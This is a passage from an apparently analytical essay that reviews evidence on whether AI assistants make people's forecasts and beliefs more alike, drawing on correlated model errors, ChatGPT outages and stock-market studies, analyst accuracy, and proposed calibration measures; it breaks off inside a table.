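Three models would then be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro's figure is 1.3. Someone who checked ChatGPT's answer against Claude's and Gemini's would learn very little from their agreement.

### How much of the correlation comes from the outcome

If an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% has a negative error, and if it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than 0% has a positive one. Forecasters' errors are therefore correlated across questions, even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

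Suppose every event has either a 70% or a 30% chance. Two forecasters estimate these chances with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. The unpredictability of the events adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and their own mistakes add 0.2² = 0.04. Only the 0.21 is shared, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.04} = 0.84.$$

That is higher than 0.77, although these two forecasters share no mistakes. Two forecasters who knew the exact chance of every event would have a correlation of 1.

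Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing research from 2014. But that research can't have used the same questions, and the correlation depends heavily on which questions are asked. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

Spiro's figures do allow a rough correction. Suppose the Metaculus crowd's forecast was the best available probability, so that its Brier score of 0.084 measures the error nobody could have avoided. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.162, after removing each model's average bias. The outcome alone would then produce a correlation of 0.084/0.162, or about 0.52. The correlation between the models' departures from the crowd forecast is

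$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.162 - 0.084}{0.162 - 0.084} \approx 0.52.$$

The corrected correlation is more relevant to the effective size of a crowd, because the earlier example measured errors from the best available probability. At this correlation, the three models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Excluding questions with probable leaks raises the corrected correlation to about 0.6 and lowers the effective number of models to about 1.4.

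The models seem to share a large part of their error, though less than the 0.77 correlation suggests. Some of this shared error may come from missing the same news, since the crowd could follow events and the models couldn't search. A correlation also doesn't measure error that is the same on every question, so it leaves out the models' shared tendency to overestimate "yes", which averaging their forecasts can't remove.

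### Whether people's errors are any more independent

Good human forecasters also tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed 6,608 people's forecasts on 497 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of the questions, about twenty times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because good forecasters will all be wrong when the outcome is a real surprise.

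The same analysis compared the effects of sharing a method and sharing information. After adjustment for question difficulty and each person's accuracy, people with the same forecasting training were wrong together no more often than people with different training. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than people on different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, but the result suggests that assistants that search the same pages could share errors even if their makers trained them differently.

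*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 between the errors of people and GPT-5 models on ForecastBench. I would give this figure almost no weight, because something is probably wrong with how the forecasts and outcomes were matched. The human forecasts in the paper's data have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% every time would give and about four times the public's score in ForecastBench's own results. Telling the model to reason like a contrarian halved its error, which is also odd. In the paper's other dataset, forecasts of the effects in 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.216.

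*TimeSeek* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with prediction markets, uses the size of each error and ignores its direction, which removes much of the correlation that the outcome creates. The models' errors correlated with the market's at 0.19 to 0.41, so models and traders found partly different questions hard. Similarly, when Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with prices in active markets, the best mix gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight.

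### Newer models

The models in Spiro's test are now old. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared newer ones on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They measured the distance between the models' probabilities, so the questions' outcomes couldn't make the models look more similar than they were. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 and an open model that the researchers had trained for forecasting gave forecasts further from Gemini 3 Pro's.

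They then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where forecasting 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so most of its value to the combination came from differing from the other models.

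Two excellent forecasters will give similar probabilities because both are right, so similar probabilities don't necessarily indicate shared errors. The team results are therefore more informative than the distances between probabilities, though 113 questions is a small sample and the researchers gave no margins of error.

If different models were one forecaster with some noise, they would gain no more from reading each other's reasoning than copies of one model would. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this on 202 Metaculus questions. Groups of three models made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast, which is lower when the forecast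 gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

| Group | Background facts | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different for each model | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each copy | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

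Discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models and, if anything, worsened them in groups of copies of the same model. The one statistically significant gain is small, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 62% instead of 61%, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for running four tests. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also points out that the study didn't measure whether the different models' errors were less alike. Still, groups of different models had lower log loss than groups of copies even before discussion, as expected if their errors partly cancelled.

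Douven found that these differences can be useful even when the forecasts are poor. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 94 market questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended, without searching the web. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. A statistical formula for weighting the models, fitted to earlier questions, scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy had almost no bearing on its weight.

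The formula gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Calculating such weights requires a record of past questions, which someone comparing three chatbots doesn't have. The poor result of Metaculus' team of all 274 bots suggests that a plain average of many models can also forecast poorly when the models search the web.

### The same wrong facts and the same metaphors

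Models also tend to give the same wrong answers to questions of fact. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

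Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers often include a tempting wrong answer that people who had never met would also choose. More worryingly, accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions that strong models still miss are unusually misleading. But the result gives little reason to expect that assistants will make more independent errors as they improve.

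*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that when nine models labelled texts, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. On 5% of the items, all nine were wrong.

Open-ended requests have no correct answer, so researchers measure how alike the responses are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models converge on the same few ideas. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time and supposedly gave two main kinds of answer, that time is a river or that it is a weaver.

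In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than the sculptor or the pickpocket. Many rarer images also appeared, such as a candle and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried.

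Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger objection is that the original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. They instead took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither study included metaphors from people, though, and many people would presumably say "river" too.

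Wright and colleagues found that models' factual claims have become more varied. But on country-specific topics, the models' knowledge was closer to the English Wikipedia than to the local-language edition. People in many countries may therefore get an English-language view of their own affairs, whichever assistant they ask.

### Whether forecasters moved toward the models

Spiro's second study looked for the models' influence in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022, and its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd had tended to move toward the three models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it would have done so anyway if both were moving toward the truth. Spiro therefore estimated

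$$\text{crowd's shift} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{outcome} - \text{earlier forecast}) + \beta_2(\text{models' forecast} - \text{earlier forecast}).$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ is like the weight on advice, but it measures how far the whole crowd moved toward the models beyond its general movement toward the truth. The estimate was 0.023, or 2.3% of the way, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result doesn't rule one out, but the 95% interval of −0.027 to 0.073 makes a large effect unlikely.

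The timing is a bigger problem than the statistical power. The later forecasts were made as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, before GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro existed. Anyone who consulted an AI in early 2023 was using a much weaker model, which may have given quite different forecasts. Metaculus also reports a median, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot, and its users are unusually skilled. The study therefore provides very little evidence about ordinary users in 2026.

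Spiro also found that the variance of the crowd's forecasts did not fall. But this variance measures how much the crowd's forecasts differed from question to question, so it can't show whether individual forecasters came to agree with each other.

### Whether people had the same biases first

In the third study, Spiro compared the average bias of the models and the crowd on each topic. A positive bias means that they overestimated how often the events would happen.

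| Topic | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models' bias (points) | Crowd's bias before | Crowd's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The pattern of the crowd's biases correlated with the models' pattern at 0.87 before ChatGPT and at −0.28 afterward. If people had been copying the models, the correlation should have risen. Spiro concludes that the models learned biases people already had, and that the danger is that the models will confirm those biases.

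Models could plausibly share the crowd's errors, since they learn from what people write, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between their errors rests on five topics and falls to about 0.55 without technology, which had 16 questions in the earlier period. The crowd and the models are also judged against the same outcomes, so if, by chance, unusually few of those 16 technology events happened, both would appear to have overestimated them by a similar amount. The later drop could also be due to chance (p = 0.92).

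If Spiro is right, though, people gain less from AI advice than its accuracy suggests. An assistant that shares its user's bias can't correct it, and its agreement will feel like independent confirmation.

### Style, opinion and probability

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence on language, perspectives and reasoning. The evidence of change outside the laboratory is clearest for language, where the paper cites research showing that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have become less varied as the use of language models has spread. Less varied writing does not show whether people's beliefs have converged or become better or worse calibrated, because two people can write in the same style while one argues that a recession has a 20% chance and the other an 80% chance.

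Much of the research on opinions that Sourati and colleagues discuss is about what models write. Models tend to reproduce dominant, often Western, views, and when asked to speak for a group, they may capture its average opinion but miss the disagreement within it. Sourati and colleagues argue that offering the same suggestions to millions of users will narrow what those users think. This prediction is reasonable, but narrow answers from a model are not evidence that its readers' opinions have narrowed.

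The same gap affects an analysis by the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch. According to MediaCat UK's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, he used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, to argue that social media amplifies fringe views while chatbots nudge people toward the political center. All the major models showed this tendency, including Grok, which its maker has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. One likely reason is that models learn from sources such as Wikipedia, which stay close to the consensus.

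The experiments on conspiracy theories show that a chatbot arguing for the mainstream view can move people toward it. In everyday use, sycophancy works against this effect, especially when people are looking for support.

Even a strong pull toward mainstream opinion would improve calibration only where that opinion is right, as it usually is about conspiracy theories. Mainstream opinion was wrong about how soon AI would solve a Millennium Problem. If the public had moved toward the consensus forecast of 5%, people would have agreed with each other more but been more surprised by the outcome.

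When people adjust their probability estimates toward the same advice, their estimates converge somewhat. If everyone moves 40% of the way from their own estimate to the same forecast, the standard deviation of their estimates falls by 40%. Assistants' answers vary somewhat between conversations, so the real fall would be a little smaller. The reported results of the 2023 forecasting experiment don't include the spread of forecasts, so they can't confirm this.

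Whether the whole public is converging depends on how many people consult an assistant. Suppose 10% of the public does so about an event and gives the assistant's forecast a weight of 0.4. If that forecast equals the public's average, the standard deviation of beliefs across the whole public falls by only 3%. If half the public consults an assistant, it falls by 18%.

The change is even harder to see when the assistant disagrees with the public. Suppose people's estimates average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the assistant says 80%. If the 10% of people who consult it move 16 points towards its answer on average, their estimates become more similar to each other but further from everyone else's, so the overall standard deviation falls by less than 1%. An ordinary opinion survey would almost certainly miss such a small fall.

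## What financial markets show about shared AI advice

A shift in beliefs too small for an opinion survey to detect might still show up in stock market data, because anyone who buys or sells a share is betting on a company's future and exchanges record every trade. Many investors now ask AI for help. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors, people who trade with their own money, and found that nearly half already used generative AI. Most used it to gather and interpret financial data, while fewer let it influence what they hold. Nearly one in five investors use AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions, according to a report by the trading platform eToro cited by Katanich (2025).

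Market data can show whether investors act more alike, and whether prices move too far and then come back. The data can't show directly whether investors are well calibrated, because trades don't reveal the probabilities investors have in mind.

### What an outage can reveal

Comparing investors who use ChatGPT with those who don't would say little about its effect, because the two groups probably differ in age, wealth and interest in the news. But ChatGPT sometimes stops working without warning, and everyone who relies on it loses access at once. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because an accident does what they would otherwise have to do by random assignment. The estimated effect of an outage is

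$$\text{outcome during the outage} - \text{average outcome at the same time on ordinary days}.$$

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours and lasted 101 minutes on average. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 and stayed down until the market closed. The study compares each stock's trading that afternoon with its trading in the same hours on the five previous trading days, leaving out one day that had its own outage.

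The method works only if nothing else made the outage days different. OpenAI reported causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and database problems, and none had an obvious connection to the stock market.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

The data cover 2,340 stocks in five-minute intervals. The study identifies retail trades by their prices, because brokers often give small investors a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote.

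| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | Down 5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | Down 6.3% |
| Three measures of disagreement, based on trading volume | Up 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations |
| Share of stock movements explained by one common factor, within industries | 14.1%, compared with 20.8% |
| The same share across the whole market | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% |
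| How one-sided retail orders were | No clear change |
| Price volatility within five-minute intervals | Down 9% |
| Market-wide part of volatility | Down 27.5% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices actually paid | Down 4.4% |

From this, He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". When ChatGPT is available, investors receive similar answers and trade on them together. This is the problem of shared error in a crowd, where the share price is the crowd's forecast.

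The study also tests whether the trading people have in common is well informed. If people sell because they have learned something true about a company, its price should fall and stay down, but if they are overreacting, it should later recover. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling was followed by further small price falls over the next 15 minutes and then a recovery within three to five days. This pattern was weaker during outages, but outages made less difference for companies with a lot of recent news, where ChatGPT presumably had more varied material to draw on.

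Retail investors also traded more against overnight price moves during outages, buying after falls and selling after rises. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that language models extend recent trends too far. An investor is less likely to buy a falling share if ChatGPT predicts that it will keep falling.

### How much the outages prove

The study infers disagreement from unusually heavy trading, not from investors' reported beliefs. Its reasoning is that people who agree about a share's value have little reason to trade it with each other. But people also trade because they need cash or have just been paid. Two of the three measures compare a stock's trading with the market's, so they can rise just because trading in the rest of the market has fallen.

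Even if the measures do capture disagreement, individual investors may not have changed their beliefs. Some people stopped trading during the outages, and those who continued may already have had more varied views. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, makes this more plausible because it found that access to a chatbot made people more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. An outage may therefore remove a particular kind of investor for an hour or two.

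The most direct test of herding is whether nearly all retail orders in a stock are on the same side, buying or selling. Orders were no less one-sided during ChatGPT outages. The balance between buying and selling varied only 1% to 2% more from one interval to the next, and a drop in the number of trades would make it somewhat more variable anyway. Across the whole market, the common factor in retail orders explained 3.0% of their variation during outages and 3.2% otherwise, a difference that could easily be chance. Such a small change in retail trading seems unlikely to have caused such a large change in how prices moved together.

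The sizes of the effects are also suspicious, because retail trading fell by only about a twentieth while market-wide volatility fell by more than a quarter. A simpler explanation is that some of the comparison days were unusually turbulent. The March 20 outage accounts for almost a tenth of all the outage time, and its comparison days came from the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Fear of a banking crisis was moving the whole market that week, so an ordinary afternoon would look calm by comparison.

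In one check, the study excludes outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but it doesn't account for announcements on the comparison days. In another, it dates each outage a day earlier than it happened. Retail trading appeared to fall at those earlier times too, by about half as much as in the real outages. That fall could be chance, but it suggests that trading may already have been slowing before ChatGPT failed. Comparing each outage with other hours of the same day, as well as with earlier days, would help settle this.

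The evidence of overreaction is weak as well. For selling, the differences between outages and normal times are mostly significant only at the 10% level, and the difference after five days isn't significant. The results for buying suggest the opposite of overreaction. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail buying came before gains that were still visible five days later. During outages, heavy buying was followed by worse returns after three days (significant at the 1% level). We would expect this pattern if ChatGPT were helping people choose what to buy. The paper's reason for concentrating on selling, that people can sell only what they own and so think about it more carefully, doesn't justify setting the buying result aside.

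Investors who switched to Claude or Gemini during an outage still had AI advice, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, toward understating the effect of losing AI altogether.

The ChatGPT outages are fairly good evidence that some retail investors consult it while trading, but much weaker evidence that it makes their beliefs more alike.

### The same pattern, read as good news

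In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) had already studied eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. They too found that trading volume, volatility and price impact (how far a trade moves the price) fell during them. But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the outages had kept well-informed investors from trading.

Both readings are possible because informed trading and noisy trading can have the same effects on the market. Share dealers lose money to anyone who knows more than they do, so they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Well-informed trades also move prices, as they should. An outage will therefore narrow the gap and make prices move less if ChatGPT helps investors understand a company's results, but also if it leads many investors to trade on the same bad idea.

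Other details favor the idea that investors were using ChatGPT to process news. The fall in volume was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. It also began only about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. This suggests that people were reading and analyzing with it, and not using it to place orders. Professionals cut back more than retail investors did. (Chong puts the fall in volume at roughly 10%, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another article from the same university, puts it at roughly 6%.)

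Cheng, Lin and Zhao also looked beyond the outages and found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, meaning that prices better reflected how companies were doing. This result matters more for public beliefs because it concerns the accuracy of the crowd's forecast, not just how similar its members are.

### How both could be right

Cheng, Lin and Zhao's result comes largely from professionals in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, while the study by He covers retail investors over two years in which AI use was spreading quickly. The same tool can improve prices when it gives a few skilled people better information and harm prices once a large part of the market relies on it.

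*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models this idea. As more investors adopt AI, their trades carry more information, but their errors also become more correlated, so market efficiency rises at first and later falls. The paper uses outages to estimate how exposed each company was to ChatGPT, and finds that more exposed companies had larger efficiency gains after the launch. These gains peaked after about 10.5 months, in mid-October 2023. All eight outages that Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied happened before then.

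This doesn't show, though, that ChatGPT had begun to make prices worse than they would have been without it, because there was still a gain after the peak. The models and the market also changed a great deal during those months, and either change could have moved the peak.

Cheng expects the benefit to depend on how many people use AI. Lee reports that Cheng attributes the improvement in prices to a relatively small number of users, and warns that if nearly everyone traded on the advice of a single tool there would "only be one voice in the market". Cheng adds that big institutions use several tools, which makes them less vulnerable to the failure of any one. Using several tools protects them against an outage, but much less against mistakes, since different companies' models often make the same ones.

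Real advice can be one-sided. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026), a version of ChatGPT that researchers asked to manage a portfolio chose about 20 assets, mostly large technology companies, and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. People who followed it would all have made much the same bet. But a study of actual brokerage accounts, summarized by He, found that when Italians lost access to ChatGPT, the investments within their portfolios became more correlated and the portfolios more volatile. ChatGPT seems to have been helping those investors diversify.

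### A month without ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, for about a month, which is long enough to affect how people do other work as well as how they trade.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies and could still use it. Analysts forecast company earnings, so their predictions can be checked against actual earnings. During the ban, the Italian analysts published fewer forecasts, and their accuracy fell. These effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked AI-written or who had a technical background, as one would expect if the ban caused them.

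The gap between buying and selling prices widened during the ban, whereas it had narrowed during the US outages. This may be because the ban lasted longer. In a two-hour outage, traders with fresh information trade less and dealers face less risk. Over a month, less analysis gets done, and everyone becomes less certain what a company is worth. Investors also reacted more strongly to earnings announcements during the ban, which suggests that prices had reflected less of the news beforehand.

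The Italian result is good evidence that an early version of ChatGPT helped professionals forecast. But it comes from one country and one month, and the average forecast would have improved less if ChatGPT had also made the analysts' forecasts more alike.

### More material and worse forecasts

More AI doesn't always help analysts. In December 2023, the financial data company FactSet added an AI assistant called Mercury to its platform at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examined nearly 47,000 analyses of individual companies in analysts' reports from 2022 to 2024. It compared analyses that cited FactSet with those that didn't, before and after the launch.

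After the launch, the reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods than otherwise expected. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. For comparison, earlier research on tired analysts found that accuracy fell by 0.225 standard deviations with each additional forecast an analyst issued on the same day.

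The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts in a day. Analysts with more time showed little or no decline. The enriched reports also contained more conflicting signals about whether earnings would rise or fall. Xue and colleagues gave a statistical model the information in the reports, along with company accounts and other analysts' average forecasts. The model's accuracy didn't fall after the launch, which suggests that the extra material was sound but the busy analysts couldn't use it well.

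The researchers could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled, to nearly 50%, so the people writing those reports may have changed too. Similar tests on rival data platforms found no such effects, so a general trend among data companies is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison group may have included people using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT made them more accurate, FactSet users would have fallen behind even if their own accuracy had not dropped.

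Xue and colleagues suggest that the Italian analysts lost a tool that saved them time on routine work, while the FactSet analysts gained one that gave them more to check. This explanation fits both results and implies that the effect of AI on a forecast depends partly on how much attention the forecaster has left. Investors don't seem to have valued the longer lists of sources, since the rise in trading that usually surrounds a report's release was about a fifth smaller for the enriched reports.

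### Two investing forums

Articles written with AI can also reach people who never use a chatbot. Hirshleifer and colleagues compared AI-written material on Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article before publication, with posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for memes and risky bets. By late 2024, the average estimated probability that AI had written a WallStreetBets post was about 7%.

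| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| When authors use AI more | When they write about an unfamiliar company or one with little news | After a surge in retail buying |
| Disagreement in comments after an AI-written item | Falls by about 10% | No clear change |
| Tone of later comments | Doesn't follow the AI-written item | Follows the AI-written item |
| What happens in the market afterward | Very positive articles come before a gain of about 0.35% in a week, with no later reversal | More trading, more volatility and more extreme price jumps |

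On Seeking Alpha, readers came to agree more while reading articles that predicted returns, so their growing agreement accompanied better information. On WallStreetBets, commenters adopted the sentiment of AI-written posts, but those posts did not make retail trading better informed.

Hirshleifer and colleagues show what happened after AI-written posts, but not whether the posts caused it. People on WallStreetBets turn to AI after a buying surge, so the excitement that led to the post could also have led to the price jump. The two forums' members also differ in age, wealth and experience, so it is unclear how much of the contrast between the forums is due to the editors.

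### AI agents that don't follow the herd

Investors can end up making similar trades by copying each other as well as by consulting the same adviser. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether AI traders would copy each other. They repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded a single asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

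In one version, the asset is usually worth 50, but there is a 15% chance that an event has made it worth 0 or 100. If it has, most traders receive a private signal about whether the value rose or fell, and the signal is right 70% of the time. They also see what earlier traders did. The price adjusts slowly because the dealer doesn't know whether an event has happened, so a trader can sometimes profit by ignoring the signal and following the others.

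| Decision | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents with guidance on maximizing profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the herd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Without guidance, the AI agents never herded, but part of their independence was a mistake. In one round, Claude ignored what the other traders' decisions revealed. After four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude valued the asset at 70 if its own signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would have sold on a bad signal. Taking the other trades into account, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

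The agents were also easy to confuse. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they followed their signals only 51% of the time and traded against them 25% of the time.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding, where investors copy one another. But the experiment gave the agents separate signals, while people who ask the same assistant about the same company get largely the same one. Investors who follow their own assistants' advice could therefore all buy the same share, even if none of them copied anyone else.

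### From investors to everyone else

Investors have unusually strong reasons to be right, because they lose money on bad forecasts and find out fairly soon how a trade turned out. Someone with a mistaken view about a war or an election may face no consequences. Markets also partly correct shared mistakes, because professionals can profit by betting against them. If an assistant wrongly persuades a million people that a recession is coming, no trader can correct the average answer in an opinion survey. A shared error could therefore last longer among the public than in a share price.

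The benefit of AI also depends on the user's skill. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more per year than those that didn't, and attributes the gain partly to their AI specialists. Other kinds of funds gained nothing from adopting it. If some professional fund managers can't get better results with AI, the benefit to Cheng, Lin and Zhao's investors is a poor guide to what ordinary users will gain. However, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that retail investors' profits improved relative to those of institutions.

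Outages are less useful for studying public beliefs than for studying trading. An outage prevents people from asking new questions, but they keep whatever they already learned from ChatGPT. A trader reacting to an earnings report may need a new answer within the hour, but someone's view of whether the economy is getting worse builds up over months, and two hours without a chatbot will hardly change it. Even a large effect on trading would therefore be weak evidence of how AI has shaped beliefs that form more slowly.

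In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.7 million stock-related questions put to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. They found that people asked more questions around company announcements. One of the researchers told CUHK Business School that the AI's answers gather and repeat the market's existing mood and don't independently influence trading. If assistants do the same with political and economic news, someone who asks one whether the general mood is justified will mostly hear that mood repeated.

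The FactSet result may carry over best to the public, because it doesn't depend on prices or trading. Professional analysts with too little time forecast worse when AI gave them more to read, even though the material was sound. Most people who ask an assistant about the future have less time than those analysts and less practice in weighing conflicting evidence. They can also ignore the details and accept the assistant's forecast, which the analysts couldn't do, and their accuracy then depends on how good that forecast is.

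## How to measure whether a public's beliefs are becoming better calibrated

To find out whether a public is becoming better calibrated, researchers have to ask people for the probabilities of events, wait to see whether those events happen, and repeat this for years. They also have to know who consulted an AI. Share prices can't replace the stated probabilities, because they show what investors did but not how likely investors thought anything was.

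### The measures

Suppose each of $N$ people gives a probability $p_{iq}$ for each of $Q$ questions. Let $o_q$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let $\bar{p}_q$ be the average forecast for question $q$.

| Measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual Brier score | $\frac{1}{NQ}\sum_{i,q}(p_{iq}-o_q)^2$ | Whether the typical person is becoming more accurate |
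| Individual reliability | $\frac{1}{Q}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2$ for each person, then averaged | Whether people's probabilities match how often events happen |
| Crowd Brier score | $\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q(\bar{p}_q-o_q)^2$ | Whether the average forecast is becoming more accurate |
| Variance between people | $\frac{1}{NQ}\sum_{i,q}(p_{iq}-\bar{p}_q)^2$ | Whether people's beliefs are becoming more alike |
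| Confidence gap | Average of the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, minus the share of answers on the right side of 50% | Whether people are surer than their accuracy warrants |
| Abstention rate | "Don't know" answers divided by all answers | Whether people still admit that they don't know |
| Pull of the assistant | $\beta_2$ in: shift $= \beta_0+\beta_1(o-p)+\beta_2(a-p)$, where $p$ is the earlier forecast and $a$ the assistant's | Whether people move toward the assistant by more than they move toward the truth |

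The average individual Brier score equals the Brier score of the crowd's mean forecast plus the variance of individual forecasts around that mean, so any two of these quantities determine the third.

Brier scores get worse in a year full of surprises, even if people judge as well as before. Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting the score of a simple statistical forecast on the same questions. A market price would be a stronger benchmark, but it could shift in the same direction as public beliefs if traders use the same AI assistants.

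Reliability overstates miscalibration when people answer few questions. If someone who is perfectly calibrated says 70% ten times, usually the number of events that happen won't be exactly seven. Chance alone makes their expected reliability 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021, about as bad as saying 84% and being right 70% of the time. Pooling everyone's answers avoids this problem but can hide real miscalibration. If half the people who say 70% are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time, pooled reliability is perfect even though nobody is calibrated.

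The confidence gap can hide errors in the same way. Suppose people are 95% sure on topics where they are right 80% of the time, and 55% sure on topics where they are right 70% of the time. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero.

Abstention affects the other measures too. Suppose 70% of people answer, with an average Brier score of 0.20, and the rest say "I don't know". An assistant then persuades the rest to answer, and they average 0.24. The overall average worsens from 0.20 to 0.212, although the new respondents score slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. If researchers score every "I don't know" as 50% from the start, the overall average improves instead, from 0.215 to 0.212.

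The assistant's pull, $\beta_2$, is the hardest to interpret. Suppose news raises an event's real chance from 40% to 60%. People who read the news raise their estimates to 60%, and an assistant with access to the news also gives 60%. If the event doesn't happen, people appear to have moved away from the truth and toward the assistant's estimate, though none of them consulted it. A positive $\beta_2$ is therefore weak evidence of influence unless researchers randomly assign who gets the assistant's advice.

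### When falling disagreement is good news

In each of these invented cases, the variance between people falls from 0.040 to 0.010. Error is the squared distance from the best available probability, and it starts at 0.010 for the crowd and 0.050 for the average individual.

| What happened | Crowd error afterward | Individual error afterward | Good or bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
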